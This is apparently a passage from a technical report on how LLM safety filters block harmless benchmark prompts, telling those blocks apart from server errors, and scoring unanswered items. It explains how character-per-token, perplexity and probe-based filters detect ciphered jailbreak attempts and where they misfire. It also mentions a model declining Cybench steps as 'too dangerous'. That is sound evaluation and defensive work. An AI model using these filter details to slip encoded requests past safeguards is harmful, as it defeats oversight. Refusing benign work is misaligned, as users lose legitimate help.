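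Sometimes an overlong prompt produces no error message. The bug report *Hangs on mulit-node setup when len(prompt) > max_model_len* (2025) describes a multi-machine vLLM server that hung when a prompt exceeded the model's length limit, so a user would see only a request that never finished.

Some logs already record these failures separately from filter blocks. In Eisner's logic puzzles, Kimi K3 lost 157 requests to transport failures, GPT-6 Astra lost 50, GLM-5.3 lost 36 and GLM-4.7-flash lost 34. None of the four lost any requests to filters.

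The classification depends on how well the testing program detects each provider's blocks. Moonshot reports a block on Kimi K3 as HTTP 400 with a message, and a program that does not check the message might record the block as a transport failure. Nothing in Eisner's paper suggests that this happened, but the paper does not list the error codes.

Transport failures can also be mistaken for a lack of ability. GPT-6 Astra's score on puzzles without a stated question fell from 0.98 at the easiest level to 0.57 at the hardest, where its transport failures also rose sharply. The hardest puzzles have up to 42 variables, compared with 8 in the easiest, so they probably require longer reasoning, which would make timeouts more likely. Part of the drop may come from transport failures, although the puzzles were also harder to solve.

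### HTTP 500 errors on developer forums

Developers often report code 500 errors on forums. In the OpenAI forum thread *Ugh, nonstop 500 "error processing" for 50%+ of calls (solved)*, a user experimenting with unusual tokenization wrote that certain character sequences triggered the errors, "oddly only sometimes". This claim is close to the hypothesis about character distribution, but the post is an anecdote, with no examples of the sequences, no count of failures and no comparison with ordinary text sent at the same time. The thread's title describes errors on more than half of all calls, so a general server fault may have affected the unusual strings by coincidence.

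*Repeated HTTP 500 Errors with Gemini API During Long-Running Benchmark* is a more careful report. Its author sent the same 1,000-turn test to several providers. OpenAI and xAI models completed every turn, while Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash repeatedly returned code 500. This difference suggests a problem with Google's service or with the OpenAI-style interface through which the author used it. The sample log shows errors on turns 5, 10, 15 and 16. But the post omits the prompts, the total number of errors, and whether the same turns failed again on a second run, so a reader cannot tell whether a filter rejected particular prompts or the server failed at random.

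In the thread *Persistent 500 INTERNAL Server Errors from Gemini API (generate_content)*, another developer reported that the errors persisted through several retries and with two API keys, and suspected Google's servers. The second key makes a problem with one key less likely, but the prompt could still be the cause, because the post doesn't mention testing a different text.

In an older post, *I encounter frequently error 500 from "An internal error has occurred*, jonaskahn describes errors on requests of about 8,000 tokens that went away when the prompt was shorter. That fits Google's own example of an input that is too long. But shortening a prompt also removes some of its text, so either the length or something in the deleted part could have caused the error.

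## Which filters could react to character statistics

Anthropic's API reported the blocked Claude requests as filter decisions, so server faults cannot explain them. If the character hypothesis is right, the filter reacted to the mix and arrangement of characters, regardless of the text's meaning. Several kinds of filter could do this, and each would produce a different pattern of blocks.

### Characters per token

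Safety filters sometimes miss harmful requests written in a cipher that the model can decode. *Broken-Token* (Zychlinski and Kainan, 2025) proposes a filter for such cases that ignores a prompt's meaning and measures only its characters per token.

Encoded text contains few of the common strings that have tokens of their own, so a tokenizer has to build it from many short pieces. The filter takes three steps:

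1. It tokenizes the prompt, which the service has to do anyway.
2. It divides the number of characters by the number of tokens.
3. It flags the prompt if the result is below a threshold.

In one example, 613 characters of Martin Luther King's "I have a dream" speech take 128 tokens in GPT-4o's tokenizer, or 4.8 characters per token. The same passage takes 294 tokens, or 2.1 characters per token, in a Caesar cipher that shifts every letter three places along the alphabet. The filter's threshold for this tokenizer is 2.92, so it flags only the cipher.

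Zychlinski and Kainan collected about 20,000 English prompts from seven public datasets and converted each into five forms: binary code, Base64 (a standard way to write data as text), a Caesar cipher, reversed text, and "leetspeak", which replaces letters with similar-looking digits. For each of four tokenizers, they then chose the threshold that best separated ordinary prompts from encoded ones.

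| Tokenizer | Threshold | Accuracy on all prompts | Ordinary prompts flagged (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 2.69 | 99.8% | 0.8% |
| GPT-4o | 2.92 | 99.8% | 0.8% |
| Llama 3.2 | 2.71 | 99.9% | 0.4% |
| Gemma 3 | 2.81 | 99.7% | 1.2% |

The paper gives no false-alarm rate, so the last column is an estimate from its other results. With Qwen 3's tokenizer, the filter was 99.6% accurate at separating ordinary prompts from each of Base64, binary code, the Caesar cipher and leetspeak. Four such different encodings are unlikely to produce the same number of misses, so nearly all the errors were probably ordinary prompts that the filter flagged. These prompts made up half of each comparison, so an overall error rate of 0.4% means that the filter flagged about 0.8% of them.

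The rate could be much higher on other kinds of text. About two-thirds of the ordinary prompts came from three datasets about the video game Dota 2, a science museum display and ethical dilemmas. A benchmark full of code, formulas or tables of numbers would have fewer characters per token to begin with.

The filter also confuses Chinese and Arabic with encoded text. Zychlinski and Kainan address this with a second tokenizer, from the older model GPT-2, which often splits a single Chinese character into several tokens. Three Chinese characters can take six tokens, and each token decodes to at least one character on its own, so the decoded pieces contain more characters in total than the original text. This never happens with English or encoded English, so a service could use the difference to exempt such scripts from the threshold.

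A short encoded passage in a long ordinary prompt barely changes the average, so the researchers also apply the threshold to a sliding window of a few tokens.

They did not test words with spaces between the letters, but the result is easy to estimate. A five-letter word and the space after it have 6 characters. At a fragmentation rate of r, the word gains 4r spaces on average and breaks into 1 + 4r pieces. If each piece is one token,

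characters per token = (6 + 4r) / (1 + 4r)

This value falls from 6 at a rate of 0 to 2 at a rate of 1. It crosses the four thresholds at rates between 0.40 and 0.49, or at somewhat lower rates in real text, where some pieces take up more than one token.

A filter like this would explain why DeepSeek-V3 failed on more contracts as the text broke up, and why the same contracts kept failing. But it would have stopped nearly every contract by a rate of about 0.5, and Tong and colleagues reported almost total failure only at 1. A threshold close to 2 would fit better. The filter would also have to let short prompts through, because DeepSeek's reasoning model solved most of the math problems that Zhuo and colleagues had padded with invisible characters, even though those texts had only about 1 character per token.

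Claude Fable 5.1's results on spaced digits are harder to explain this way. From Anthropic's token counts, Desyatirikov inferred that Claude's tokenizer groups compact digits in threes and gives the spaces around a number their own tokens. Forty compact digits would then take 14 tokens, or 2.9 characters per token. If spaces between single digits also get their own tokens, the spaced version has 79 characters in 79 tokens, or exactly 1 character per token. A filter with a sliding window could block the spaced version and pass the compact one. But 25 spaced digits also have 1 character per token, and they almost always got through.

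A threshold on the whole prompt's average would explain only part of the results. It could separate 25 digits from 28, since each extra digit lowers the average slightly, but it should then have blocked every longer number too, and many of those requests succeeded. The opening words "gathered" and "harvested" are longer than "ate", so they probably raised the average and should have made a block less likely, yet most of the blocks came on prompts with those two verbs.

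### Token entropy and perplexity

Token entropy would be a poor basis for a filter meant to catch text split into single letters. Entropy peaks when a text is partly fragmented and then falls, so a filter that blocked high entropy would block fewer contracts at a fragmentation rate of 1 than at the peak. A filter that blocked low entropy could also block short ordinary prompts. Characters per token keeps falling as fragmentation increases, so it is the only one of the two measures that matches failures that increase up to full fragmentation.

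Perplexity filters are older than the characters-per-token filter and also look for abnormal text. They use a language model to measure how predictable each token is from the tokens before it:

perplexity = exp( −(1/N) Σ ln p(tᵢ | t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁) )

N is the number of tokens, and p is the probability that the model gave to the actual next token. A perplexity of 10 means the text was as hard to predict, on average, as a choice among ten equally likely tokens. Zychlinski and Kainan describe two versions from a 2023 paper by Jain and colleagues. One compares the perplexity of the whole prompt with a threshold, and the other checks the prompt in sections.

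Zychlinski and Kainan measured perplexity on their own prompts with three small language models. Perplexity did not clearly separate ordinary text from encoded text until they also used the number of characters per token.

Text split into single letters may even get a normal score from a perplexity filter. After "t h r o u g", a good language model gives h a probability close to 1 as the next letter, so most tokens in a fully spaced contract are easy to predict.

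Perplexity gives the wrong prediction for the spaced digits. If the digits are random and the model predicts a space at every second token, each digit has ten equally likely values and each space is nearly certain, so the perplexity of the number is √10, or about 3.2. In compact form, each token is one of 1,000 possible three-digit groups, so the perplexity is about 1,000. A perplexity filter should therefore have blocked the compact number, but Fable 5.1's filter never did.

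### Classifiers that treat encoded text as a warning sign

A classifier learns from labeled examples which texts to block. If many of the harmful examples are encoded, the classifier can learn to treat encoded-looking text as a warning sign, even without an explicit rule about characters.

Anthropic's *Understanding Sonnet 4.5's API Safety Filters* lists Base64 strings, hexadecimal sequences and git commit hashes (the long codes that identify versions of software) as harmless content that can trigger the model's filters, because it may resemble an attempt to disguise a request. Very long system prompts with complicated conditions can also trigger them. These filters guard against help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, so the page is only indirect evidence about the cyber filters on later models.

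Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe how Anthropic built a newer version of its weapons filter. They mention that Anthropic trains its input classifiers to block ciphers. The newer filter evaluates the prompt first and then the reply as the model writes it, always together with the prompt, because an encoded reply can look harmless by itself. It has two stages:

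1. A linear probe computes a weighted sum of the model's internal activations, the numbers that the model produces while it processes the text. This costs little because the model has already computed them.
2. If the probe's score is high enough, the filter combines it with the verdict of a separate language model, and this combined score decides whether to block.

SC Media, citing Anthropic's system card, reports that Fable 5's cyber filter also screens internal activations first, and a second classifier then makes the final decision. Anthropic trained the filter on harmful conversations about hacking and on attacks generated by automated testers. SC Media does not describe the form of those attacks, but if they included encoded text, the filter could have learned to flag strings of digits.

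This design could explain several features of the blocks that a simple count cannot. Activations depend on every token and its context, so changing one digit or reversing two sentences can push a borderline prompt over the threshold. Activations also differ between models, which may be why the same prompt was treated differently on Fable 5.1 and Sonnet 5.5.

Length can matter too. In training, Cunningham and colleagues average the probe's score over consecutive tokens, so that one odd token does not count as harmful by itself. A long run of odd tokens would then weigh more than a short one. This fits the direction of the jump between 25 and 28 digits, but not its abruptness.

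A filter with a low overall block rate can still block unusual text often. When Anthropic ran the weapons filter on real traffic, the filter flagged 0.05% of requests, down from 0.38% for the previous version. But rows of spaced digits are very rare there. If one request in 100,000 contained them, blocking every such request would raise the overall rate by only 0.001 percentage points.

Fable 5's cyber filter has a wide safety margin, so a request "has to look very clearly safe" to get through, according to Anthropic. A row of meaningless digits is harmless but may give a classifier no clear sign that it is safe. This could explain why Fable 5.1's filter blocked nonsense words and descriptions of repeated digits as well as spaced numbers. It does not explain why the compact number always got through, unless the simple instruction to repeat a sentence made that prompt look safe enough.

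A later Anthropic post divides cyber requests into four groups, from prohibited to benign. The prohibited group includes "obfuscation", meaning disguising malicious code to hide it from security software. A filter trained to recognize disguised code might plausibly react to unreadable strings. The post lists reverse engineering of malware and the analysis of security logs as benign. If Fable 5's filter classified the puzzles of zeros and ones as reverse engineering, or the audits in *GlobeBench* as security logs, these blocks were false positives by Anthropic's own categories.

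Fable 5's filters check every request and everything the model reads, including files and search results, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*. A small part of a long prompt could therefore trigger a block.

The blocks on medical questions have a simpler explanation. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) states that Fable 5 launched in June with almost all biology queries blocked, and Okonkwo and colleagues ran their tests in July. On August 7, Anthropic announced a new version of the filter that reduced biology-related switches to a fallback model by about 85%. To make it, the company rewrote the filter's rules to allow more harmless uses, produced new training examples from the rules and retrained the classifier. None of these changes concerned the form of the text. The filter's breadth accounts for the many blocks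 on rare diseases, although most of the licensing exam questions still got through.

Microsoft also looks for encoded text. Its Prompt Shields, an optional part of its content filters, are meant to detect attempts to override a model's rules, including "encoding attacks" such as using ciphers or character transformations to get around the rules. The documentation doesn't explain how the detector works, so it could use a statistical test, a trained classifier or both. Microsoft's description covers the purpose of the encoding as well as its presence, and that purpose can't be determined by counting characters.

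Another Microsoft feature, Spotlighting, converts outside documents to Base64 to signal that the model should trust them less, so encoded text is a normal input for models on this service. The conversion also makes documents longer, and Microsoft warns that large ones may then exceed the size limit. If an evaluator turns Spotlighting on, long documents could therefore fail for a reason unrelated to their content.

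### Keyword lists in Chinese chat services

In March 2025, Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues tested the web chats of DeepSeek, Kimi, Qwen, Doubao and Baidu for *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services*. They wrote 80 politically sensitive questions in English, simplified Chinese and traditional Chinese, and sent each of the 240 versions to every service five times. DeepSeek blocked 88 of them at least once, Baidu 186 and Doubao 14.

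The researchers also recorded the network traffic, which showed when each block occurred. When DeepSeek, Kimi, Qwen and Doubao blocked a question before answering it, they did so in all five runs. Of the 349 questions that had a reply blocked at least once, only 29 had one blocked in every run. It makes sense that reply blocks varied more, because the question stays the same in each run while the model's answer changes.

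Every question that a service blocked on input contained at least one keyword combination that triggered the filter on its own. Qwen, DeepSeek and Doubao blocked the same questions in both forms of Chinese but a largely different set in English. These results suggest that the filters matched word lists with separate entries for each language.

A keyword filter would explain why certain contracts failed repeatedly on DeepSeek-V3, but not why spacing made the failures more common. An exact match needs an intact word, so stray spaces should make blocks rarer. Removing all spaces before the search would not explain the increase either. It might produce false matches, since "web ombudsman" contains "bomb" without the space, but it would also make the ordinary and spaced versions of a contract identical, so the filter would block both or neither.

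The study covers web chats, and an API may have different filters. It also shows that a user can easily mistake one kind of refusal for another. Doubao's filter sent a fixed apology that looked like a normal reply from the model. In DeepSeek's chat, Ablove and colleagues had to inspect the network traffic to tell whether a filter had blocked the question, a filter had blocked the answer, or the model itself had refused.

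### Language checks and the model's own caution

A service could also reject text whose language it does not recognize. Language detectors typically compare short sequences of letters with those that are common in each language, such as "th" and "ing" in English. Spaces between letters break up these sequences, so a detector might not recognize a fully spaced contract as English.

Such a check would be much less likely to block the other prompts, because the fruit prompts and the puzzles of zeros and ones began with ordinary English, and the medical questions were entirely in English. Neither Anthropic nor Microsoft mentions a language check in its descriptions of these filters. The nearest documented example is Zychlinski and Kainan's GPT-2 test, which keeps Chinese and Arabic from being mistaken for code.

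The model itself can also refuse. Anthropic trains Fable 5 to decline dangerous requests in addition to running classifiers, and many other developers train their models similarly. A cautious model might decline text that it cannot read or that it takes for a disguised request. It would normally reply with a sentence of refusal, and a local copy of the same model should refuse too.

The API's labels rule out the model's own caution as the cause of most of the Claude cases. Caution could still explain some of DeepSeek-V3's refusals, but it would not produce an "internal error".

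### The mechanisms compared with the cases

In the table, "yes" means the mechanism could produce a case's main pattern, and "partly" means it could produce some of the blocks but conflicts with others.

| Case | Characters per token | Trained classifier | Keyword list | Language check | Model's own caution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3, contracts in single letters | Yes | Possible | No | Possible | Refusals only |
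| Fable 5.1, spaced digits | Partly | Yes | No | No | No |
| Fable 5, zeros and ones | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| Opus 5, puzzles in formal notation and prose | Partly | Yes | No | Partly | No |
| Four Claude models, *GlobeBench* | Partly | Yes | Partly | No | No |
| Fable 5, medical questions | No | Yes | Partly | No | No |
| Opus 5.5, options in reverse order | No | Yes | No | No | Possible |

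The results on puzzles in formal notation are the closest to what a characters-per-token filter would produce on a Claude model. A rule such as "V1 = Halden ⇒ V5 = 4" has 20 characters and would probably take at least ten tokens, or at most 2 characters per token. A filter with one of Zychlinski and Kainan's thresholds would flag a prompt full of such rules, and Opus 5's filter blocked all the formal versions. But it also blocked 12% of the prose versions, which a characters-per-token filter would almost always pass.

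The puzzles of zeros and ones are evidence against a filter that counts symbols, because prompts with more rows of symbols were blocked less often. Reversing the order of the options greatly changed the refusal rate but hardly changed the characters, which is incompatible with any filter that only counts characters. A keyword list can't explain that result either, for the same reason.

A trained classifier could explain every Claude case, but this is limited support for the explanation because a classifier can learn almost any pattern, so few results could contradict it. Evidence that blocks tracked characters per token exactly, regardless of subject and wording, would have counted against it, but none of the studies found that. Stronger support comes from Anthropic, which has published descriptions of such classifiers and confirms that they run on Fable 5 and Fable 5.1.

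Fewer mechanisms in the table can be ruled out for DeepSeek-V3 because so little is known about its failures. Of these mechanisms, a characters-per-token filter fits the failures best, but prompts over the length limit would also explain many of them, and there is no evidence that DeepSeek or another host used such a filter.

No provider is known to block text on character statistics alone. Zychlinski and Kainan present their filter as ready for use but do not report that any service has adopted it. The services behind Gemini 3.0 Flash, GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 Haiku let fully spaced text through, so they cannot have been enforcing thresholds like these at the time. A provider could still use characters per token as a first check that takes little compute, and send odd prompts to a classifier, which would then decide whether to block them. From the outside, these blocks would look the same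 as those from a classifier working without the first check.

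## What unanswered items do to a benchmark score

How a benchmark scores unanswered items can affect the results more than any real difference between models. In *GlobeBench*, Claude Opus 5 scores 16% if blocked items count as wrong and 44% if they are excluded. Both scores are correct, but each depends on an assumption about the unanswered items.

### The formulas

Suppose a benchmark has N items, and a model answers A of them and gets C right.

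- All-item score = C / N
- Answered-only score = C / A
- Highest possible score = (C + N − A) / N

The all-item score is also the lowest score the model could have got if it had answered every item, because it counts every missing item as wrong. Counting them all as right gives the highest possible score. If a model answers 60 of 100 items and gets 45 right, its all-item score is 45%, its answered-only score is 75%, and its highest possible score is 85%.

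One equation connects the three. Let q be the coverage (A / N), a the accuracy on the answered items, and b the accuracy the model would have had on the others:

full score = qa + (1 − q)b

The all-item score sets b to 0, the answered-only score sets b to a, and the upper bound sets b to 1. The results give q and a but no direct information about b.

The all-item score shows about how often a user who sends similar requests through the same filter can expect a correct answer, regardless of why answers are missing. But it counts a block as a wrong answer, even though a user can see a block and try another model, while a wrong answer may go unnoticed. The score can also go out of date when only the filter changes. After Anthropic loosened Fable 5's biology filter in August, July's all-item scores on medical questions no longer described the current service.

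The answered-only score is a good estimate of the model's ability only if the model would have done about as well on the missing items as on the ones it answered. When an evaluator has no grounds for that assumption, the bounds are the safest result to report, though they may be too wide to be useful.

### Whether the missing answers are a random sample

Statisticians call answers "missing completely at random" if their absence has nothing to do with the items. A server that drops one request in ten regardless of content comes close to this. The answered items are then a fair sample, and any error in the answered-only score is due to chance.

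Answers are "missing at random" if they are missing more often in some known groups of items, such as code or games, but not on the harder or easier items within a group. The answered-only score is then biased, but an evaluator can correct it by weighting each group by its share of all the benchmark's items.

If the missing items are harder or easier than the answered ones even within each group, the answers are "missing not at random". Researchers can't detect or correct the resulting bias using only the answers they received.

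Answers blocked by a filter are unlikely to be missing completely at random, because filters react to content. The resulting bias can raise or lower a score. Judging by other models' results, the puzzles of zeros and ones that Fable 5's filter blocked were harder than the rest. But Opus 5's filter blocked all the formal versions of Eisner's puzzles, which may have been easier than the prose versions because they state the rules directly.

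### *GlobeBench* with the blocked items left out

Filters blocked between 41% and 80% of the 1,632 items in *GlobeBench* for each of four Claude models. The table treats blocked items as unknown. It counts empty replies as wrong, because nearly all of them came from a model that had used up its output budget.

| Model | Correct | Blocked | All-item score | Score on unblocked items | Highest possible score |
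|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 809 | 0 | 49.57% | 49.57% | 49.57% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 430 | 675 | 26.35% | 44.93% | 67.71% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 353 | 668 | 21.63% | 36.62% | 62.56% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 260 | 1,044 | 15.93% | 44.22% | 79.90% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 119 | 1,309 | 7.29% | 36.84% | 87.50% |

How empty replies are counted matters mainly for Fable 5.1, which had 82 of them. If they also count as unanswered, its answered-only score rises to 40.02% and its upper bound to 67.59%. The answered-only scores of the other three Claude models change by at most 0.3 percentage points.

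The missing answers create far more uncertainty than the choice of items does. *GlobeBench* reports 95% confidence intervals that are less than 5 points wide for every model, while the bounds in the table are 41 to 80 points apart. The intervals for the blocked models treat every missing answer as a known failure, so they greatly understate the uncertainty.

GPT-6 Astra ranks first on both all items and unblocked items, but the bounds alone do not prove that it is better than the four blocked models, since each could in theory have scored higher than Astra. To do so, Opus 5 and Fable 5 would each have had to solve 53% of their blocked items, Opus 5.5 56% and Fable 5.1 68%. Each figure is higher than that model's score on its unblocked items, so Astra's lead holds unless the blocked items were easier than the others.

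The evidence suggests the opposite for Opus 5 and Fable 5. Their filters blocked more of the items whose answers depend on an event more than 40 turns earlier, and every model did worse on those items.

Grok 4.6's second place, with 28.13%, is much less secure. Opus 5.5 would have overtaken it by solving 4% of its own blocked items, Fable 5.1 by solving 16%, Opus 5 by solving 19%, and Fable 5 by solving 26%. All four would probably have solved that many, which would have put Grok 4.6 in sixth place.

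Some rankings hold no matter what the blocked answers would have been. Opus 5.5's lowest possible score is higher than the scores of 14 of the 16 models without blocks, all except Astra and Grok 4.6. But it is only 17 items above the highest of those 14, Qwen 3.8 Max, and each model ran once, so chance could explain that lead. The bounds don't determine the order of the four blocked Claude models, because all their ranges overlap.

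The all-item score can also make a newer model look worse than an older one. Fable 5 ranks far below Claude Opus 4.8, which scored 20.04% and had no items blocked. Fable 5 would have matched that score if it had solved 16% of its blocked items, and it solved 37% of the items that weren't blocked.

Blocks also affect comparisons between groups of models. The 12 general-purpose models without public weights solved 23.5% of all items, against 15.3% for the six with public weights. If only answered items are counted, the first group's score rises to about 29%, and the gap grows from 8 points to 14. Blocks also affect which domain looks easiest. Games were easiest across all 20 models, but enterprise software was slightly easier when the four blocked models were excluded.

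### Reweighting by domain or by length

If the filter blocked one kind of item more than another, an evaluator can calculate the accuracy within each kind and then combine the results in the benchmark's original proportions:

reweighted score = Σ (N_g / N) × (C_g / A_g)

Here g stands for a group of items, and N_g, A_g and C_g are its total, answered and correct items.

*GlobeBench* gives enough detail to do this roughly by domain for Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5. The blocks are listed separately only for code and games, so the other three domains form one group. These are the results for Fable 5.1:

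| Group | All items | Unblocked | Correct | Accuracy on unblocked items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 526 | 152 | 38 | 25% |
| Games | 334 | 323 | 169 | 52% |
| Other domains | 772 | 489 | 146 | 30% |

Code makes up 32% of the benchmark but 16% of the items that reached Fable 5.1, while games make up 20% of the benchmark and 34% of those items. Restoring the original proportions lowers Fable 5.1's score from 36.6% to 32.9% and Opus 5.5's from 44.9% to 43.0%.

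All four models' scores can be reweighted by how far back the deciding event lies, using three groups: up to 40 turns, more than 40 turns, and no recorded distance.

| Model | Score on unblocked items | Reweighted by distance | Reweighted by domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 | 44.9% | 44.2% | 43.0% |
| Opus 5 | 44.2% | 37.9% | not enough data |
| Fable 5.1 | 36.6% | 36.6% | 32.9% |
| Fable 5 | 36.8% | 32.2% | not enough data |

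Opus 5's score changes most. Among the items its filter didn't block, it solved 67% of those with a distance of up to 40 turns and 28% of those with a longer distance. The longer-distance items make up 73% of the benchmark but only 56% of the unblocked items, so Opus 5's near tie with Opus 5.5 comes largely from an easier selection of items.

The two corrections give different results for Fable 5.1. Its filter blocked the same share of items on both sides of the 40-turn line, so reweighting by distance leaves its score unchanged, while reweighting by domain lowers it by almost 4 points. A third grouping could give another result. Reweighting is limited because it removes only the bias from uneven blocking across the chosen groups, and it assumes that the blocked and unblocked items within each group are equally hard.

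It also needs enough answers in every group. Fable 5 has only eight unblocked items among the 32 with no recorded distance, so each of those eight has to represent four items.

A model's score without blocks is much easier to estimate for a group with few blocked items. Fable 5.1's filter blocked 11 of the 334 game items, so its score on games would have been between 50.6% and 53.9% with no blocks. GPT-6 Astra scored 53.0% on games, and Grok 4.6 scored 35.3%. Fable 5.1 is therefore about as good as Astra on games, although its all-item score on the whole benchmark is less than half of Astra's. This does not show that the two would also score about the same on code.

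### Comparison on items that every model answered

Another approach is to score only the items that every model answered. Every model's score then covers the same items, so no model gets a higher score from an easier set.

*The LALA Benchmark* (Foster, McGillivray and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on questions about language and literature. Experts graded the answers against reference answers written by the question writers. Counting only the 187 of 222 questions that every model had answered changed no score by more than 1.3 points and left the top eight models in the same places, so missing answers had hardly affected the main ranking. Claude Fable 5, in first place, rose from 72.3% to 73.5%.

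That reassuring result depended on having few gaps. Only 41 of the 4,012 replies (1%) to the full set of 236 questions were blank, but they fell on 39 different questions, so the comparison lost 17% of the benchmark. Each added model with gaps of its own increases the loss. In *GlobeBench*, Fable 5's blocks alone would leave at most 323 of the 1,632 items, and the other three blocked models would probably remove many of those. Including Fable 5.1 in a comparison on Eisner's puzzles would leave no more than 14 of 600.

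The remaining items may also be unusual because no filter blocked them, so a comparison on them may leave out whole subjects. Foster and colleagues also point out that a model loses credit for a good answer whenever any other model left that question blank. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview answered every question, but its score still fell from 64.4% to 63.4%.

An evaluator can reduce the loss by comparing two models at a time on the items that both answered. But the items then differ from pair to pair, so the results may not combine into a single ranking. For example, model X could beat Y on one set of items, Y could beat Z on another, and Z could beat X on a third.

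### Fourteen answers from Claude Fable 5.1

Eisner reports both F1, which gives credit for partial solutions, and a stricter measure called task success, which requires every fact and the final action to be correct. Fable 5.1's task success rate is 1.7% across all 600 puzzles, or 10 puzzles. It answered only 14, so its rate on the puzzles it answered is 71%.

Fable 5.1's score is based on only fourteen answers, so chance could have affected it a lot. The 95% confidence interval, calculated with the Wilson method, a standard one for proportions in small samples, runs from about 45% to 88%. That range would place Fable 5.1 anywhere from the middle of the table to level with the leader.

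Even that range is too narrow, because it assumes that the 14 puzzles are a random sample. They are the ones the filter let through, and nobody knows what set them apart. Eisner notes that several were among the hardest in the benchmark, so they were not all easy. Each hidden world also appears in five versions, and some of the 14 may be versions of the same world, in which case they provide less evidence than 14 separate puzzles. Without any assumption about the missing answers, Fable 5.1's task success could be anything from 1.7% to 99.3%.

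The same calculation is more informative for models with higher coverage. The counts below are calculated from Eisner's rounded percentages. The missing answers include both blocks and transport failures.

| Model | Correct | Answered | All-item score | Answered-only score | Highest possible score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 482 | 550 | 80.3% | 87.6% | 88.7% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 445 | 600 | 74.2% | 74.2% | 74.2% |
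| Claude Sonnet 5 | 251 | 445 | 41.8% | 56.4% | 67.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 239 | 591 | 39.8% | 40.4% | 41.3% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 237 | 393 | 39.5% | 60.3% | 74.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 223 | 424 | 37.2% | 52.6% | 66.5% |
| Kimi K3 | 187 | 443 | 31.2% | 42.2% | 57.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 10 | 14 | 1.7% | 71.4% | 99.3% |

GPT-6 Astra's lowest possible score is above the highest possible score of every other model except Fable 5.1, so it ranks ahead of those models under any assumption about the missing answers. GPT-6 Sol also stays ahead of Fable 5, though by only one puzzle in the worst case.

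The order of Opus 5.5 and Opus 5 is much less stable. Opus 5.5 is ahead by 16 puzzles on the all-item score but 12 points behind on the answered-only score. If Opus 5 had solved 26 (15%) of its 176 blocked puzzles, it would have beaten even Opus 5.5's highest possible score. It solved more than half of the puzzles that weren't blocked, so it is very likely the better model on these puzzles, even though the service built on it returned fewer correct answers.

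### Conventions in published benchmarks

*JMed48k* (Xun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on questions from Japanese licensing exams for health professions. It counts refusals, unreadable answers, server errors and missing outputs as wrong, partly to give every model's score the same denominator and to prevent models from improving their scores by declining difficult questions. If only answered questions counted, a model could score 100% by answering only the ten questions it was most likely to get right.

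The second reason is strong for refusals the model writes itself. It is weaker for server errors, which are little evidence of medical knowledge either way, and for filter blocks, which don't come from the model. Still, a filter that happened to block hard questions would also raise a score that counts only answered questions.

Counting unanswered items as wrong can also lower a model's score for a sensible reply. Xun and colleagues removed the images from some questions to see how much the models relied on them. In a small share of replies, OpenAI's GPT-5 models then gave no answer and explained that the figure was missing. The main results count these replies as wrong, which makes the images look slightly more useful than if the models had guessed and sometimes been right. The researchers examined these refusals in a separate test that forced the models to guess.

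Foster and colleagues also give missing answers zero in their main results, but they recalculate some scores without them. This matters most for two versions of Ministral 3 14B, an open-weight model. In a second run with reworded questions, the Reasoning version produced no readable text for 35.5% of prompts. With GPT-5.6 Sol as the judge, it scored 19.3%, against 27.9% for the Instruct version. When the failures were excluded, the Reasoning version led by 29.8% to 28.3% on the 199 questions for which it had at least one usable answer. Its low score therefore came mainly from missing text, although a lead of 1.5 points is too small to show that it is the better model.

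In that run, filters blocked 47 of Fable 5's 2,131 prompts, or about 2%, and these also scored zero. This barely changed its score, and Fable 5 stayed in first place.

Eisner labels the scores of heavily blocked models as lower bounds and argues that a benchmark that counts refusals as failures partly measures which models get past their filters. Reporting coverage next to each score makes this visible. But the main table is sorted by all-item F1, which puts Fable 5.1 last, so a reader who looks only at the order will think it is the weakest model.

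How to score an unanswered item depends on the test. Zhao and Lin give AI agents office tasks in pairs, one in which the agent should act and one in which it should refuse because the person asking lacks permission. They count a filter block as a safe stop in the forbidden task, unless the agent has already done harm, and as a failure in the permitted task. Suppose a model stops correctly in 90% of forbidden tasks and completes 90% of permitted ones. If a filter then blocked a random 20% of all tasks before the model could act, safety would rise to 92% and completion would fall to 72%. A high safety score could therefore come partly from the filter.

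Zhao and Lin's main measure avoids rewarding this because it requires success in both halves of a pair, so a block on the permitted task makes the pair fail. They also give two versions of this score to handle 174 runs in which the agent asked someone to verify a request and the test had no scripted reply. The main results leave these runs out because the test was at fault. Counting them as failures lowers the models' scores by 0.2 to 7.7 points. The top two models, Gemini 4 and Claude Sonnet 5.5, are only 2.5 points apart, so their order could reverse if the leader lost several points more than the other.

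## How to test whether a failure is a block or a lack of ability

The highest and lowest possible scores show how much unanswered items could affect the result, but not why the answers are missing. To find the cause, an evaluator can change one thing at a time and check whether the failure goes away. The first checks take very little effort and often identify the cause. All of the checks should use harmless text.

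### Keep the raw responses

For every attempt, the evaluator should save the status code, error message, stop reason, policy category, name of the answering model, number of output tokens and time. A filter block, an empty reply and a crash all look the same if a program keeps only the text of the reply. Since October 2026, Inspect has also kept the response headers and the provider's ID for each request, including retried ones, according to UK AISI's *Changelog* (2026). An evaluator can send that ID to the provider and ask what happened.

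A missing answer is not evidence of inability if the response is labeled as a filter block or gives an explicit length error. A complete but wrong answer suggests that the model can't do the task, at least with text in that form. Unlabeled empty replies and error codes such as 500 need further tests.

Searching for stock phrases is less reliable. In *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems*, Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026) investigated an unexpectedly low score on Cybench, a set of 40 hacking challenges. They found the model had sometimes declined key steps as "too dangerous". A search for "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry" found a few such cases but missed clear refusals that were worded differently. In their example, they also remove incomplete runs before the analysis. An evaluator looking for blocks should count those runs first, since some may have ended because of a block.

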